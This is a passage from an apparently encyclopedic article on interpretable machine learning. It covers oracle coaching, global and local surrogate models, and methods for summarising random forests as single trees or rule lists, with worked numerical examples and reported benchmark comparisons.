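| T | True answers for the training inputs | Ordinary tree learning |
| R | The oracle's answers for the training inputs | Pedagogical extraction in its simplest form |
| P | The oracle's answers for the production inputs | Extraction from oracle data, as in 2006 |
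| T + R | Both answers for each training input | |
| T + P | True answers for old cases, the oracle's answers for new ones | Oracle coaching in its usual form |
| R + P | The oracle's answers for old and new cases | |
| T + R + P | Everything | |

The name in the second row follows Johansson and colleagues, who in 2022 described pedagogical extraction as learning from the original training inputs with the opaque model's predictions as targets. T + R differs from R when the oracle disagrees with a training label. In a two-class problem, T + R then contains two copies of the example with opposite labels, which roughly cancel out within a leaf. With R alone, the oracle's prediction replaces the training label.

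The 2009 experiment used a group of neural networks as the oracle and genetic programming to evolve the trees. Across 26 data sets, trees evolved from T alone had the lowest accuracy of all seven combinations. Two of the six combinations with oracle data were significantly more accurate than T alone. For the other four, the advantage could be due to chance.

### How a batch changes the tree

Suppose the oracle grants a loan only to applicants who have never missed a payment and earn more than 30,000, and the tree may contain only one test. The training data has 100 past applicants, and the production data has 40 new ones, with low incomes more common among the new applicants. For simplicity, assume the oracle makes no mistakes on the training data.

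| Group | Oracle's answer | Training data | Production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, income above 30,000 | grant | 50 | 16 |
| No missed payment, lower income | refuse | 10 | 14 |
| Missed payment, income above 30,000 | refuse | 25 | 2 |
| Missed payment, lower income | refuse | 15 | 8 |

A tree that tests only for missed payments gets the second group wrong, and a tree that tests only income gets the third group wrong. On the training data, the missed-payments tree makes 10 errors and the income tree makes 25, so a learner that minimises errors chooses the missed-payments tree. But that tree disagrees with the oracle on 14 of the 40 new applicants (65% fidelity). A tree trained on the production data tests income and disagrees on only two (95% fidelity).

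If the learner gets both sets with equal weight, splitting on missed payments again makes fewer errors, 24 against 27 for income. If each production case counts w times, the totals become 10 + 14w for missed payments and 25 + 2w for income, so the tree switches to income once w exceeds 1.25. In their 2012 experiments, Johansson and colleagues got further improvements by adjusting the relative weights of the training data and the oracle's data.

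They also found that production data and training data together gave significantly better results than the oracle's data alone. The training data hurt in the example only because the batch is unusual and the oracle is always right. With a real oracle, the true answers in the training data can outweigh some of its mistakes. The additional cases also make the choice of tests more reliable further down the tree, where few production cases remain.

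### Results on public data sets

Later experiments covered more oracles and more kinds of transparent model. *One Tree to Explain Them All* (Johansson, Sönströd and Löfström, 2011) used a single tree to approximate a random forest. *Accurate and interpretable regression trees using oracle coaching* (Johansson, Sönströd and König, 2014) applied oracle coaching to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

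| Year | Data sets | Oracles | Transparent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 26 | Several kinds | Decision trees and rule lists |
| 2011 | 30 | Random forests | J48 trees and evolved trees |
| 2012 | 30 | Random forests and bagged radial basis function networks | J48 trees and JRip rule lists |
| 2014 | 32 | Neural networks and random forests | Regression trees |

J48 is a version of C4.5, and JRip is a version of the rule learner RIPPER. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs near a stored centre. Bagging trains many such networks on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions.

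In all four studies, coached models predicted significantly better than models trained on the training data alone. For classification, both accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) improved significantly. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. A tree ranks cases by the share of the class in their leaf, so an applicant in a leaf with 90% grants ranks above one in a leaf with 60%. The AUC can improve even when the predicted classes stay the same. In the 2010 study, the gains on both measures held for every pairing of oracle and transparent model.

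A significant difference over 26 or 30 data sets means the gain is consistent, but it can still be small. The studies are also not fully independent. Johansson took part in all of them, and most used data from the public UCI repository, so they probably share many data sets.

#### A single tree for a forest

In a 2011 study, a random forest labelled the test cases, and single trees coached for those cases were as accurate on them as the forest. Evolved trees were more accurate than those built by J48, but slightly larger.

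Most of the trees disagreed with the forest on some cases. With two classes, a tree that is as accurate as the forest is right in half of their disagreements. If such a tree disagrees with the forest on six of 100 cases, it corrects three of the forest's errors and adds three of its own.

#### A better oracle or a closer copy

In their 2012 analysis, Johansson and colleagues concluded that a more accurate oracle is a more promising route to better predictions than higher fidelity. A simple calculation for two classes shows how this can happen. Let a be the oracle's accuracy and f the tree's fidelity, and assume that the tree departs from the oracle equally often whether the oracle is right or wrong. The tree is right when it copies a correct answer or departs from a wrong one:

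$$\text{accuracy of the tree} = af + (1-a)(1-f)$$

With oracle accuracy a = 85% and fidelity f = 95%, the tree's accuracy is 81.5%. Raising oracle accuracy by one point increases this to 82.4%, while raising fidelity by one point increases it to 82.2%. In general, each point of oracle accuracy adds 2f − 1 points to the tree's accuracy, and each point of fidelity adds 2a − 1. Improving the oracle therefore helps more whenever f is greater than a, which is common when the tree has learned from the cases it predicts. The oracle also has more room for improvement, since perfect fidelity would add only 3.5 points in this example.

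#### Regression trees

The 2014 study also found a benefit that doesn't require production data. Training regression trees on a copy of the training set with the oracle's predictions as targets, either alone or together with the original, made the trees significantly more accurate, more compact or both.

Johansson and colleagues explain this as noise reduction. For example, three small flats might have sold for 190,000, 230,000 and 180,000, and three large ones for 330,000, 270,000 and 300,000. Each leaf of a regression tree predicts the average of its training examples, and the learner chooses tests that bring the examples in a leaf closer to that average. After a first test on size, the prices in each leaf still vary, so the learner may add more tests. If the prices are replaced by an oracle's predictions of 200,000 for every small flat and 300,000 for every large one, the values in each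 leaf are identical after the first test, and the tree stops at two leaves. This is an improvement if the remaining variation in prices was noise, but if it came from something the oracle missed, such as a balcony, the tree can no longer learn its effect.

In Löfström and Johansson's 2005 experiment, relabelling helped classification trees on only a minority of data sets. The contrast with regression may arise partly because a strong classifier can leave almost all training labels unchanged, whereas numerical predictions rarely match the training values exactly, so relabelling changes nearly every example.

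### Test inputs and test answers

Letting a learner see test data normally invalidates a test, but oracle coaching uses only the test inputs, not the true answers. The oracle labels those inputs using what it learned from the training data, so the true test answers don't influence the tree. If the oracle mislabels an applicant, the tree is trained on the wrong label, and the test counts an error if the tree repeats it. The measured accuracy is therefore a valid estimate for that batch.

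Comparing a coached tree with an ordinary tree needs more care, because the coached tree has information that the ordinary tree lacks. The comparison is fair if the user will also have the batch in advance, but it does not show that the coached tree is better on other cases. A real leak can also occur if researchers try several weights for the production data and report the one that does best on the true test answers. A bank with a new batch has no true answers, so it would have to choose the weight another way, for example by setting aside part of the training data as a mock batch.

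Even without the true answers, knowledge of the test inputs can invalidate some statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of possible answers for each case, such as {grant} or {grant, refuse}. It guarantees that the set misses the true answer no more often than a limit the user chooses. With a limit of 10% and 99 labelled cases reserved for calibration, a common version works like this:

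1. Give each calibration case a score that is high if the model considers the true answer unlikely, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and use the 90th as the threshold.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 with a probability of 90%, or slightly more if there are ties.

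A coached tree can upset this balance, because it has learned from the oracle's labels for the test inputs but not for the calibration inputs. The scores in the two groups may then differ systematically, so that a threshold set on the calibration data no longer fits the test data. In principle, treating the two groups alike is enough, for instance by having the oracle label both and training the tree on both. *Interpretable and specialized conformal predictors* (Johansson, Löfström and colleagues, 2019) describes setups that keep calibration and test data exchangeable. In experiments on many public data sets, the error limits held, and the coached trees were more accurate, which made the answer sets smaller and more informative.

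### Memorising the batch

A tree with no size limit can copy any oracle on a finite batch. For 200 applicants, it needs at most 200 leaves, one for each person. Such a tree has 100% fidelity and the same accuracy as the oracle, but it only lists the oracle's answers in tree form.

Johansson and colleagues addressed this objection in 2011. They report that a large majority of their trees were rather compact and easy to understand, and that the accuracy did not come from huge trees with perfect fidelity. This rules out memorisation as the main explanation.

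A small tree can still fit a small batch partly by luck. With 30 applicants described by 20 numerical features, each feature allows up to 29 different thresholds, and either side of a threshold can stand for "grant", so there are up to 1,160 trees with a single test. If the oracle's answers were coin flips unrelated to the features, each of these trees would have about a 0.8% chance of matching at least 22 of the 30 answers, so on average about nine of the 1,160 would do so. The learner would pick the best of them and reach a fidelity of at least 73% without having found any pattern.

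Fidelity on the production data is a poor measure of how well the tree describes the oracle in general, because the coached tree was trained on those inputs, although the oracle was not. Accuracy does not have this problem, because matching the oracle's predictions by chance does not help the tree predict true labels it never saw.

### The next batch

A coached tree has no special advantage on cases that arrive later. In the loan example, the coached tree, which tests income, has 95% fidelity on the batch it was coached on. If the next batch has the same make-up as the training data, the coached tree's fidelity drops to 75%, while the ordinary tree, which tests for missed payments, has 90%.

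One option is to build a new tree for each batch. This keeps the fit close, but the rules may change with every batch. An applicant could be refused in March and accepted in April with the same income and payment history, because different people applied in April. A lender may find that hard to defend, though it hardly matters to a chemist screening a fixed collection of molecules.

The other option is to keep the old tree and replace it only when its fidelity to the oracle drops too far. The oracle can label each new batch, so the user can measure the tree's fidelity without waiting for the true labels. This is a proper test because, unlike the original batch, the new cases were not used to build the tree.

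How much accuracy a coached tree loses on a new batch depends on the source of its advantage. Some of the advantage may come from more realistic inputs or from the oracle's smoothing, and should carry over. The rest comes from fitting one particular batch. A researcher could measure this batch-specific part by splitting the unlabelled cases at random, coaching a tree on one half and comparing its accuracy on both halves. The difference should be small for large batches from the same population as the training data, because the best small tree for such a batch is close to the best small tree for the whole population.

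### Relation to transductive and semi-supervised learning

Like oracle coaching, transductive learning aims to make predictions for particular inputs that are known in advance. Some transductive methods never produce a general rule. For example, they might link each case to its most similar neighbours and spread the known labels along those links until every case has one. Oracle coaching produces a tree or rule list that gives an answer for any input, though it may be inaccurate for inputs that arrive later.

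Semi-supervised learning uses labelled and unlabelled data to build a model for all future cases. In self-training, one of its simplest forms, a model labels the unlabelled cases it predicts with the most confidence, adds them to its training data and trains again. This can reinforce the model's own mistakes. Oracle coaching also trains on predicted labels, but the tree gets them from a stronger model. The oracle labels the whole batch, including cases it predicts with low confidence, because the tree will have to predict those too.

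Oracle coaching can be combined with semi-supervised learning. In the version Johansson and colleagues describe, the oracle learns only from the labelled training data, but a semi-supervised oracle could also use the production inputs. The 2012 analysis suggests that the tree would benefit if this made the oracle more accurate.

### A wider use of the term

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) defines oracle coaching more broadly, as training an interpretable model on the predictions of an accurate opaque model instead of on the true outcomes. It cites the papers of 2012 and 2014, but its definition leaves out production data. It also leaves out the true training answers, which improved the results in 2012. The aim has changed from predicting a batch accurately to reproducing the oracle's behaviour.

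The study describes training its trees on the forest's predictions for the training inputs, which is combination R in the table of seven. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore use "oracle coaching" for what Johansson and colleagues called pedagogical rule extraction in 2022. They apply the term to six methods, including ordinary linear regression. Methods that pick an existing tree from the forest, or build a new one to resemble the forest's trees, do not count because they do not fit a model to the forest's predictions.

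The 2014 paper may have encouraged the wider use, since it showed that relabelled training data can help when there are no production inputs. But it presented relabelling as a way to reduce noise before training, and still described oracle coaching as a method for a specific production set. The 2019 paper on conformal prediction also defines oracle coaching in terms of a specific test set.

Johansson and colleagues report that a single tree was as accurate as a random forest, but that tree had been trained on the forest's predictions for the test cases. The experiment does not show that a tree trained only on relabelled training data, which the wider definition also covers, would be as accurate.

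### Other meanings of "oracle"

Even in work on interpretable models, an oracle does not always supply labels. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, use the oracle's uncertainty to decide which training examples a small model should learn from. The examples keep their true labels. The method works as follows:

1. Train an opaque model that gives a probability for each class, and record how uncertain it is about each training example.
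2. Draw a sample of training examples, with probabilities that depend on this uncertainty.
3. Train the small model on the sample and measure its accuracy on separate data.
4. Adjust the sampling probabilities and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Seven numbers control the sampling, regardless of how many features the data have. Choosing only the most uncertain examples is often not best, so the program has to learn how uncertainty should affect the sampling.

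In a two-class example, a tree of depth 5 had an F1 score of 0.63 when trained on the original data and 0.77 when trained with this method. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. The oracle, a boosted-tree model, scored 0.84, so the method closed two thirds of the gap between the original tree and the oracle. The advantage disappears once the small model exceeds a certain size. Because the method uses only the oracle's uncertainty, the oracle and the tree don't need to use the same features. In one application, a neural network that processes text as a sequence guided a tree whose features were short strings of characters.

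Ghose and Ravindran note that in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled, the oracle can be a model or a person. TREPAN's oracle is a model, and Craven and Shavlik count generating the new inputs as part of its role, as well as labelling them.

All of these oracles can be wrong, whereas in theoretical computer science an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question correctly in a single step. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (2020) uses an oracle that is correct by construction. A program builds a random decision tree with a chosen depth and number of features, then uses it to generate training data. This tree is the oracle, a transparent model against which the paper judges what a learning algorithm recovers from the data.

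Software engineers use "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program has passed a test. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021), a review of research on producing such oracles automatically, describes a test oracle as a set of encoded expectations that a test case checks the program's output against. If a sorting program receives 3, 1, 2, the oracle might require the output 1, 2, 3. A test oracle is used to judge another system's answers, while the oracle in oracle coaching provides answers for another model to learn.

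## Surrogate models

Like "oracle", the word "surrogate" had a technical meaning in other fields before it reached work on interpretable models. Engineers use it for a fast approximation of a slow computation. A program that simulates the airflow around a wing may need hours for a single shape, and a designer may want to compare thousands. The designer can run the program for a few well-chosen shapes, fit a simple formula to the results and use the formula for the other shapes. According to *Approximation Methods in Multidisciplinary Analysis and Optimization*, the approximation is called a surrogate because it stands in for the original code.

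### From simulation to interpretability

Such approximations have several other names:

- Response surface. In 1951, Box and Wilson introduced a method for finding the best settings of a process. It fits a polynomial, usually of second degree, to the results of planned experiments.
- Metamodel, or "model of a model". Barton (2020), in *Tutorial*, credits Blanning with the term and the idea, which date from 1974, and Kleijnen with making them popular.
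- Emulator. This is usually a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its own predictions are.

Barton's example is a queue with one server, where on average one customer arrives per unit of time. He simulated 5,000 customers at each of six mean service times, three times over, and fitted two metamodels to the average wait: the line −44.19 + 61.42x and the quadratic 269.9 − 708.3x + 466.5x², where x is the mean service time. This type of queue is simple enough to have an exact long-run answer, x²/(1 − x), so it is easy to check the metamodels:

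| Mean service time | Exact average wait | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.85 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.95 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.0 |

The line gives a negative wait at 0.70. The quadratic fits better overall, but it implies that customers wait less when service slows from 0.70 to 0.75. That error might not matter for rough predictions, but it would mislead anyone using the quadratic to understand the queue.

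Surrogate models have always had purposes besides speed. In *A Comment on Blanning's “Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis”*, Kleijnen (1975) proposed linear regression as a metamodel for studying how sensitive a simulation's output is to each input. *A methodology for fitting and validating metamodels in simulation* (2000) lists understanding first among four goals, followed by prediction, optimisation, and verification and validation.

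In interpretability research, understanding became the main goal of surrogate models. A trained forest or network usually makes a prediction in a fraction of a second, so a faster copy gains little. The surrogate has to be readable, which engineers don't require. Barton, for example, mentions neural networks among the metamodels that have advanced most in recent years, but a neural network would be useless as an explanation.

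### Global and local surrogates

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes global surrogates from local ones, which approximate the opaque model only for a single prediction. The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It works roughly like this:

1. Take the case whose prediction needs explaining and create many variations of it.
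2. Have the opaque model predict an answer for each variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, typically a linear one with few features, to the weighted predictions.

Suppose an opaque model predicts a driver's accident risk from age alone, as 5 + (age − 45)²/100 per cent. The risk is 9% at age 25, 5% at 45 and 9% at 65. A local linear surrogate has a slope of about −0.3 percentage points per year of age for a driver of 30, and about +0.3 for a driver of 60. Each is accurate only for drivers close to that age. A global linear surrogate, fitted to ages spread evenly between 20 and 70, would be a flat line and show no effect of age. A global decision tree with a few leaves would do much better, so a global surrogate needs a form that suits the opaque model.

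### Measuring the fit with R-squared

Counting matching answers makes little sense for numerical predictions, which rarely match exactly, so the usual measure of fidelity is R². Let $f_i$ be the opaque model's prediction for case i, $g_i$ the surrogate's prediction and $\bar f$ the average of the opaque model's predictions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g_i - f_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}$$

In this invented example, an opaque model predicts bike rentals for four hours of a day. The surrogate is a tree with one test that separates night from day.

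| Hour | Opaque model | Surrogate | Squared difference | Squared distance from the average (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 100 | 150 | 2,500 | 22,500 |
| 5 a.m. | 200 | 150 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Noon | 300 | 350 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5 p.m. | 400 | 350 | 2,500 | 22,500 |
| Sum | | | 10,000 | 50,000 |

R² is 1 − 10,000/50,000 = 0.8, so the surrogate accounts for 80% of the variation in the opaque model's predictions. The calculation does not use the number of bikes people actually rented.

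A high overall value can also hide a poor fit in part of the data. For the two night hours alone, the average is 150 and both sums are 5,000, so R² is 0. The tree reproduces only the difference between night and day. There is no agreed value above which a surrogate counts as close enough.

Definitions also vary. Some researchers use the squared correlation between the two sets of predictions, which ignores constant errors. A surrogate whose predictions were 50 rentals too high every hour would have a squared correlation of 1, but an R² of 0.8 by the formula above. imatiach-msft (2022), a developer of an explanation toolkit, describes a function that returns R² for numeric predictions and fidelity, labelled "accuracy", for classes.

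### Fitting a new model to a forest's predictions

A random forest can be turned into rules in more ways than a neural network, because it is made of readable trees. For example, a small forest might decide on loans with three trees, one testing for no missed payment, one for income above 30,000, and one for two years in the same job. The forest grants a loan if at least two trees vote for it. Real forests have hundreds of larger trees, and people have tried to represent them by fitting a new model to the forest's predictions, finding one typical tree, or selecting rules from the trees.

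The new model can be a plain decision tree. For numerical predictions, though, a plain tree gives every case in a leaf the same number, so it needs many leaves to follow a gradual change. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed SLIM, which puts a small model in each leaf. It works with any opaque model:

1. Fit an additive model to the opaque model's predictions for the training inputs. An additive model draws one curve for each feature and adds up their values.
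2. Try splitting the inputs at many thresholds of every feature. For each split, fit a separate additive model to each side and add up the squared errors.
3. Keep the best split if it reduces the error enough, then repeat step 2 on both sides.
4. Remove splits that contribute little.

An additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The curves already capture nonlinear effects, so the remaining error comes mainly from interactions, and the splits show where those are. Searching for the splits takes a lot of computation. With 100 features and 50 thresholds each, one node requires 10,000 models, two for each possible split, so Hu and colleagues calculate the necessary sums once for each interval between thresholds and reuse them.

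One test of SLIM used about 17,000 hourly records from a bike rental system, with XGBoost as the opaque model. The resulting tree has three leaves: days off, cool working days and warm working days. Each leaf contains up to ten curves, so the model is less simple than three leaves suggest. The average number of rentals is nearly the same on working days and days off, but rentals peak during the morning and evening commute on working days and between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on days off. On test data, SLIM reproduced XGBoost's predictions with an R² of 0.986. Measured against the real rentals, R² was 0.914 for SLIM and 0.928 for XGBoost.

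On a million home loans, the surrogate SLIM matched XGBoost's predictions with an R² of 0.967. XGBoost ranked the training loans by risk of default better than SLIM did, with an AUC of 0.851 against 0.816, but both scored 0.805 on the test loans. The details that SLIM lost were apparently only the result of XGBoost overfitting the training loans.

A surrogate tree can become noticeably less accurate while its fidelity R² stays high. On a simulated data set, pruning the tree from 32 leaves to 12 lowered its fidelity R² only from 0.992 to 0.985, but raised its mean squared error in predicting the true values from 0.289 to 0.355. Random noise alone caused an error of 0.25, which no model could avoid, so the avoidable error grew from 0.039 to 0.105.

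Another limitation Hu and colleagues name is that predictions jump at the thresholds, so two nearly identical loans can get quite different results if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### Choosing or building a representative tree

The most representative tree (MRT) is the tree in the forest with the smallest average distance to all the others. The distance can depend on which features two trees use and how near the top they use them. In a simplified version, it is the number of features that only one of the two trees uses. Take three trees that use these features:

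- A: income and missed payments
- B: income and time in the job
- C: income, missed payments and age

The distance is 2 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 3 between B and C. Tree A therefore has the smallest average distance (1.5, compared with 2.5 for B and 2 for C) and represents the forest.

MRT keeps the chosen tree and its predictions unchanged. The tree may be large, test irrelevant features, and predict quite differently from the forest. In the forest with three one-test trees, each tree agrees with the majority for six of the eight combinations of answers, so its fidelity is 75% if all eight are equally common.

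An artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree built to be close to a forest. The algorithm tries many tests, measures how far each resulting tree is from the forest, and keeps the closest tree. It stops when further tests increase the distance, or leave it unchanged without improving the predictions enough. Each leaf predicts the average or most common true answer of its training examples. The forest's structure therefore determines the tests, but its predictions are not used directly.

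### Selecting rules from the forest's trees

Every path through a tree is a rule, so a forest contains thousands of rules. The method inTrees reduces them to a short list:

1. Collect the rules from all the trees.
2. For each rule, record its error, the share of training examples it covers and its number of conditions.
3. Delete conditions that are redundant.
4. Put the rule with the lowest error on the list. If there is a tie, prefer the rule that covers more examples, then the shorter one.
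5. Set aside the examples that the chosen rule covers, evaluate the remaining rules on the rest and repeat step 4.
6. Add a default answer for cases that no rule covers.

Step 2 measures errors against the true answers. The rules come from the forest, but inTrees never checks whether the finished list agrees with the forest's predictions.

### An exact copy in a single tree

All of these methods lose something. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, instead look for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input. (The title takes up a term that Breiman and Shang used in 1996 for an approximate method.)

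The exact tree can be much larger than the forest. The loan forest has three trees with two leaves each, and its exact tree has the same total of six leaves. But a forest of 11 one-test trees, each on a different yes-or-no feature, has 22 leaves, while its exact tree has 924 because the votes must be counted along every path.

The algorithm of Vidal and colleagues starts from the fact that all the thresholds in the forest together cut the input space into boxes. Inside a box, no test changes its outcome, so the forest's answer stays the same. A region is a block of neighbouring boxes, and the smallest possible depth of an exact tree for region R is

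$$\text{depth}(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all boxes in } R \text{ have the same answer} \\ 1 + \min\limits_{\text{splits}} \max\big(\text{depth}(R_{\text{left}}),\ \text{depth}(R_{\text{right}})\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program computes this for smaller and smaller regions and stores each result for reuse. With ten features and three thresholds per feature, there are about a million boxes and ten billion regions, so the program also uses upper and lower limits on the depth to skip most of them. Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere.

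The tests used six data sets and small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. These are the average numbers of leaves:

| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
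| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

On three data sets, the tree with the fewest leaves that exactly copies the forest is smaller than the forest, and for pulsars it is short enough to read. On the other three, it has between 170 and 890 leaves. Finding this tree took about four minutes on average and 23 minutes for breast cancer, and the time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version also guarantees an exact copy, but not the fewest leaves. It took 0.28 seconds on average and produced about 20% more leaves.

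Many of the leaves describe inputs that never occur, such as pregnant men. Pruning removes every test that has no training examples on one side. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training inputs, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on other inputs. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) remarks that pruning does not seem to affect the quality of the predictions, and average accuracy barely changed (80.4% before and 80.3% after). But accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6% for breast cancer and rose from 74.6% to 75.0% for diabetes, so on both data sets some pruned trees disagreed with the forest on test cases.

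### Twelve methods compared

Earlier comparisons of methods for representing forests were small. One covered two methods on six data sets, another four methods in three simulations. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods:

| Approach | Methods |
|---|---|
| New model fitted to the forest's predictions | Linear model; plain tree; CTree and MOB (trees that choose features by statistical tests); SLIM and GUIDE (trees with a simple model in each leaf) |
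| Representative tree | MRT; ART |
| Rules from the forest's own trees | inTrees |
| Rules from new trees fitted to the forest's predictions | SIRUS (keeps rules that recur often); node harvest (averages overlapping rules); RuleFit (adds up rules and linear terms) |

An ordinary tree trained on the true answers served as a reference. Each forest had 500 trees. Where possible, each leaf of an interpretable tree had to hold at least 10% of the training examples, which allows at most ten leaves.

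There were 11 simulation settings, eight for regression and three for classification, and the researchers repeated each 100 times. One involved recognising digits on a display whose segments are sometimes wrong. Another had 100 features, of which only five affected the outcome. The 67 benchmark data sets comprised 28 regression and 39 classification tasks, with ten-fold cross-validation. Mairhöfer and colleagues ranked the methods on each data set by several measures:

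- Match in predictions: the typical difference from the forest's numerical predictions on test cases, or the share of classes that differ.
- Match in variables: the average share of variables that either the method or a tree in the forest uses, but not both. With ten variables, a method that uses income and age differs from a tree that uses income and time in the job on two of them, or 20%.
- Size: the number of tests, conditions or coefficients.
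- Prediction of the true outcomes: R² for numbers and an F1 score averaged over all classes. A further measure for numbers, the AIC, also penalises size.
- Computing time.
- In the simulations, the shares of relevant and irrelevant variables that the method used.

No method was best at everything:

| Aim | Regression, simulated | Regression, benchmark | Classification, simulated | Classification, benchmark |
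|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the predictions | Node harvest most consistent | SLIM | Plain tree and reference tree | inTrees |
| Match the variables | Node harvest | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT | MRT, then inTrees |
| Small size | ART | ART | ART | ART and CTree |
| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | SLIM | CTree for digits, inTrees for an interaction of two variables | inTrees |

SLIM matched the forest's numerical predictions best on 23 of the 28 benchmark data sets. The linear model was among the top three on 14 data sets but beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues still prefer the linear model where it does about as well, because it has a single set of coefficients instead of a separate set for each leaf. GUIDE and the linear model matched the forest best in the simulations with linear effects.

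For classification, inTrees had the best average rank, followed by CTree and the plain tree. The plain tree led on the 13 largest data sets and CTree on the 13 with the fewest variables. For regression, inTrees was among the worst at predicting the true outcome, and in some simulations it did worse than always predicting the average. This may be partly because the researchers used the original selection procedure only for classification. For regression, they sorted the rules once, by error, coverage and length, and kept the first ones that fitted within the size limit.

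ART needed three or four tests in the regression simulations and two to five in the classification simulations, while MRT needed up to 671. ART and RuleFit were the slowest methods on the benchmark regression tasks, with a median runtime of about one minute.

### Matching predictions or matching variables

In the simulation with exponential effects, 8 of the 100 variables mattered. MRT used all 100, which matched the forest's use of variables best, but its predictions matched the forest's worst. Node harvest matched the forest's predictions best, typically using seven of the relevant variables and none of the irrelevant ones.

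Much of this is due to how a forest is grown. Each test could use only one of ten randomly picked variables, and the chance that all ten are irrelevant is about 42%, so the trees often had to split on noise. Averaging over 500 trees cancels most of the effect on the predictions, so a method that copies the predictions can ignore the noise variables. A single tree from the forest includes these variables without the averaging. MRT also has a built-in advantage on this measure, because it picks its tree by comparing the variables that the trees use.

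The reverse happened in the simulations with linear effects, where the linear model matched the predictions well but the variables poorly. Related variables can cause a similar mismatch in practice. If rent always rises with income, a surrogate can use income alone and match the predictions of a forest that uses both. A bank that relied on this surrogate would wrongly conclude that the forest ignores rent. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore warn against treating a surrogate's tests as the forest's just because the predictions agree. Their measure of variables is rough, since two models can use the same variables with different thresholds. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods had a perfect score.

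### Missing results and uneven comparisons

The study covers only random forests, and only methods implemented in R that work with the chosen forest package. The forests had a minimum node size of 10% of the training examples, far above the usual setting, which may have made them easier to imitate. The study did no tuning for individual data sets. The ranks also don't show how far apart the methods were.

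Six of the twelve methods are missing from the classification results. The researchers used the linear model only for regression. The software for SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and node harvest could not handle the classification tasks, and the software for SIRUS handled only three of them. The success of inTrees therefore came against five competitors rather than eleven.

Size is also hard to compare. For trees, the count includes tests but not the coefficients of models in the leaves. GUIDE often produced a single linear model with no tests, so its size was counted as zero. Leaving out the coefficients also makes GUIDE and SLIM look better on the AIC than they should.

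Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 regression data sets, mostly because of numerical errors. ART and RuleFit each exceeded the 24-hour limit in every run on two regression data sets, and SLIM failed in some runs on four. RuleFit also produced no results for two classification data sets. The average ranks therefore cover different sets of tasks. Three of the methods may become harder to use because CRAN, the main archive of R packages, removed node harvest in 2022 and inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026 after their maintainers left problems unresolved.

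## Model compression and knowledge distillation

Researchers trained one model on another's answers long before anyone called this distillation. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN to train a decision tree on a neural network's answers. Around the same time, others started from ensembles of trees, because these predict better than a single tree but are too complex for people to read.

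### From an ensemble to one tree or rule set

In 1996, Breiman and Shang turned a group of bagged trees into a single tree, which they called a born-again tree. They used the group to label artificial cases, then trained the new tree on them. Its accuracy on test data came close to the group's.

Domingos (1997), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples Via Multiple Models*, did something similar for rules. His method CMM, short for "Combined Multiple Models", uses the same rule learner twice:

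1. Train many rule sets on random resamples of the data.
2. Generate a large number of new examples and label them with the ensemble's predictions.
3. Add the original examples and run the rule learner once more on everything.

In a longer article, Domingos (1998) tested CMM on 26 data sets with bagging and the rule learner C4.5RULES. On average, CMM kept 60% of the accuracy that bagging had added. For example, if a single rule set reached 80% accuracy and the ensemble 86%, CMM's rule set would reach 83.6%. With CMM, the rules also changed less when the training data changed.

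CMM's rule sets were typically two to six times as complex as those from C4.5RULES, so some of their added accuracy may come from their larger size. Domingos found that changing the number of artificial examples trades accuracy against complexity. In the PRELIM experiments, which capped the size of the trees, CMM's way of generating examples tended to make trees worse.

In *From Ensemble Methods To Comprehensible Models*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana avoided the extra training data by selecting the solution in the ensemble most similar to the combined solution. They measured similarity by comparing the models' predictions, whereas the most representative tree in a forest can be chosen by the features it tests.

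### From an ensemble to a small network

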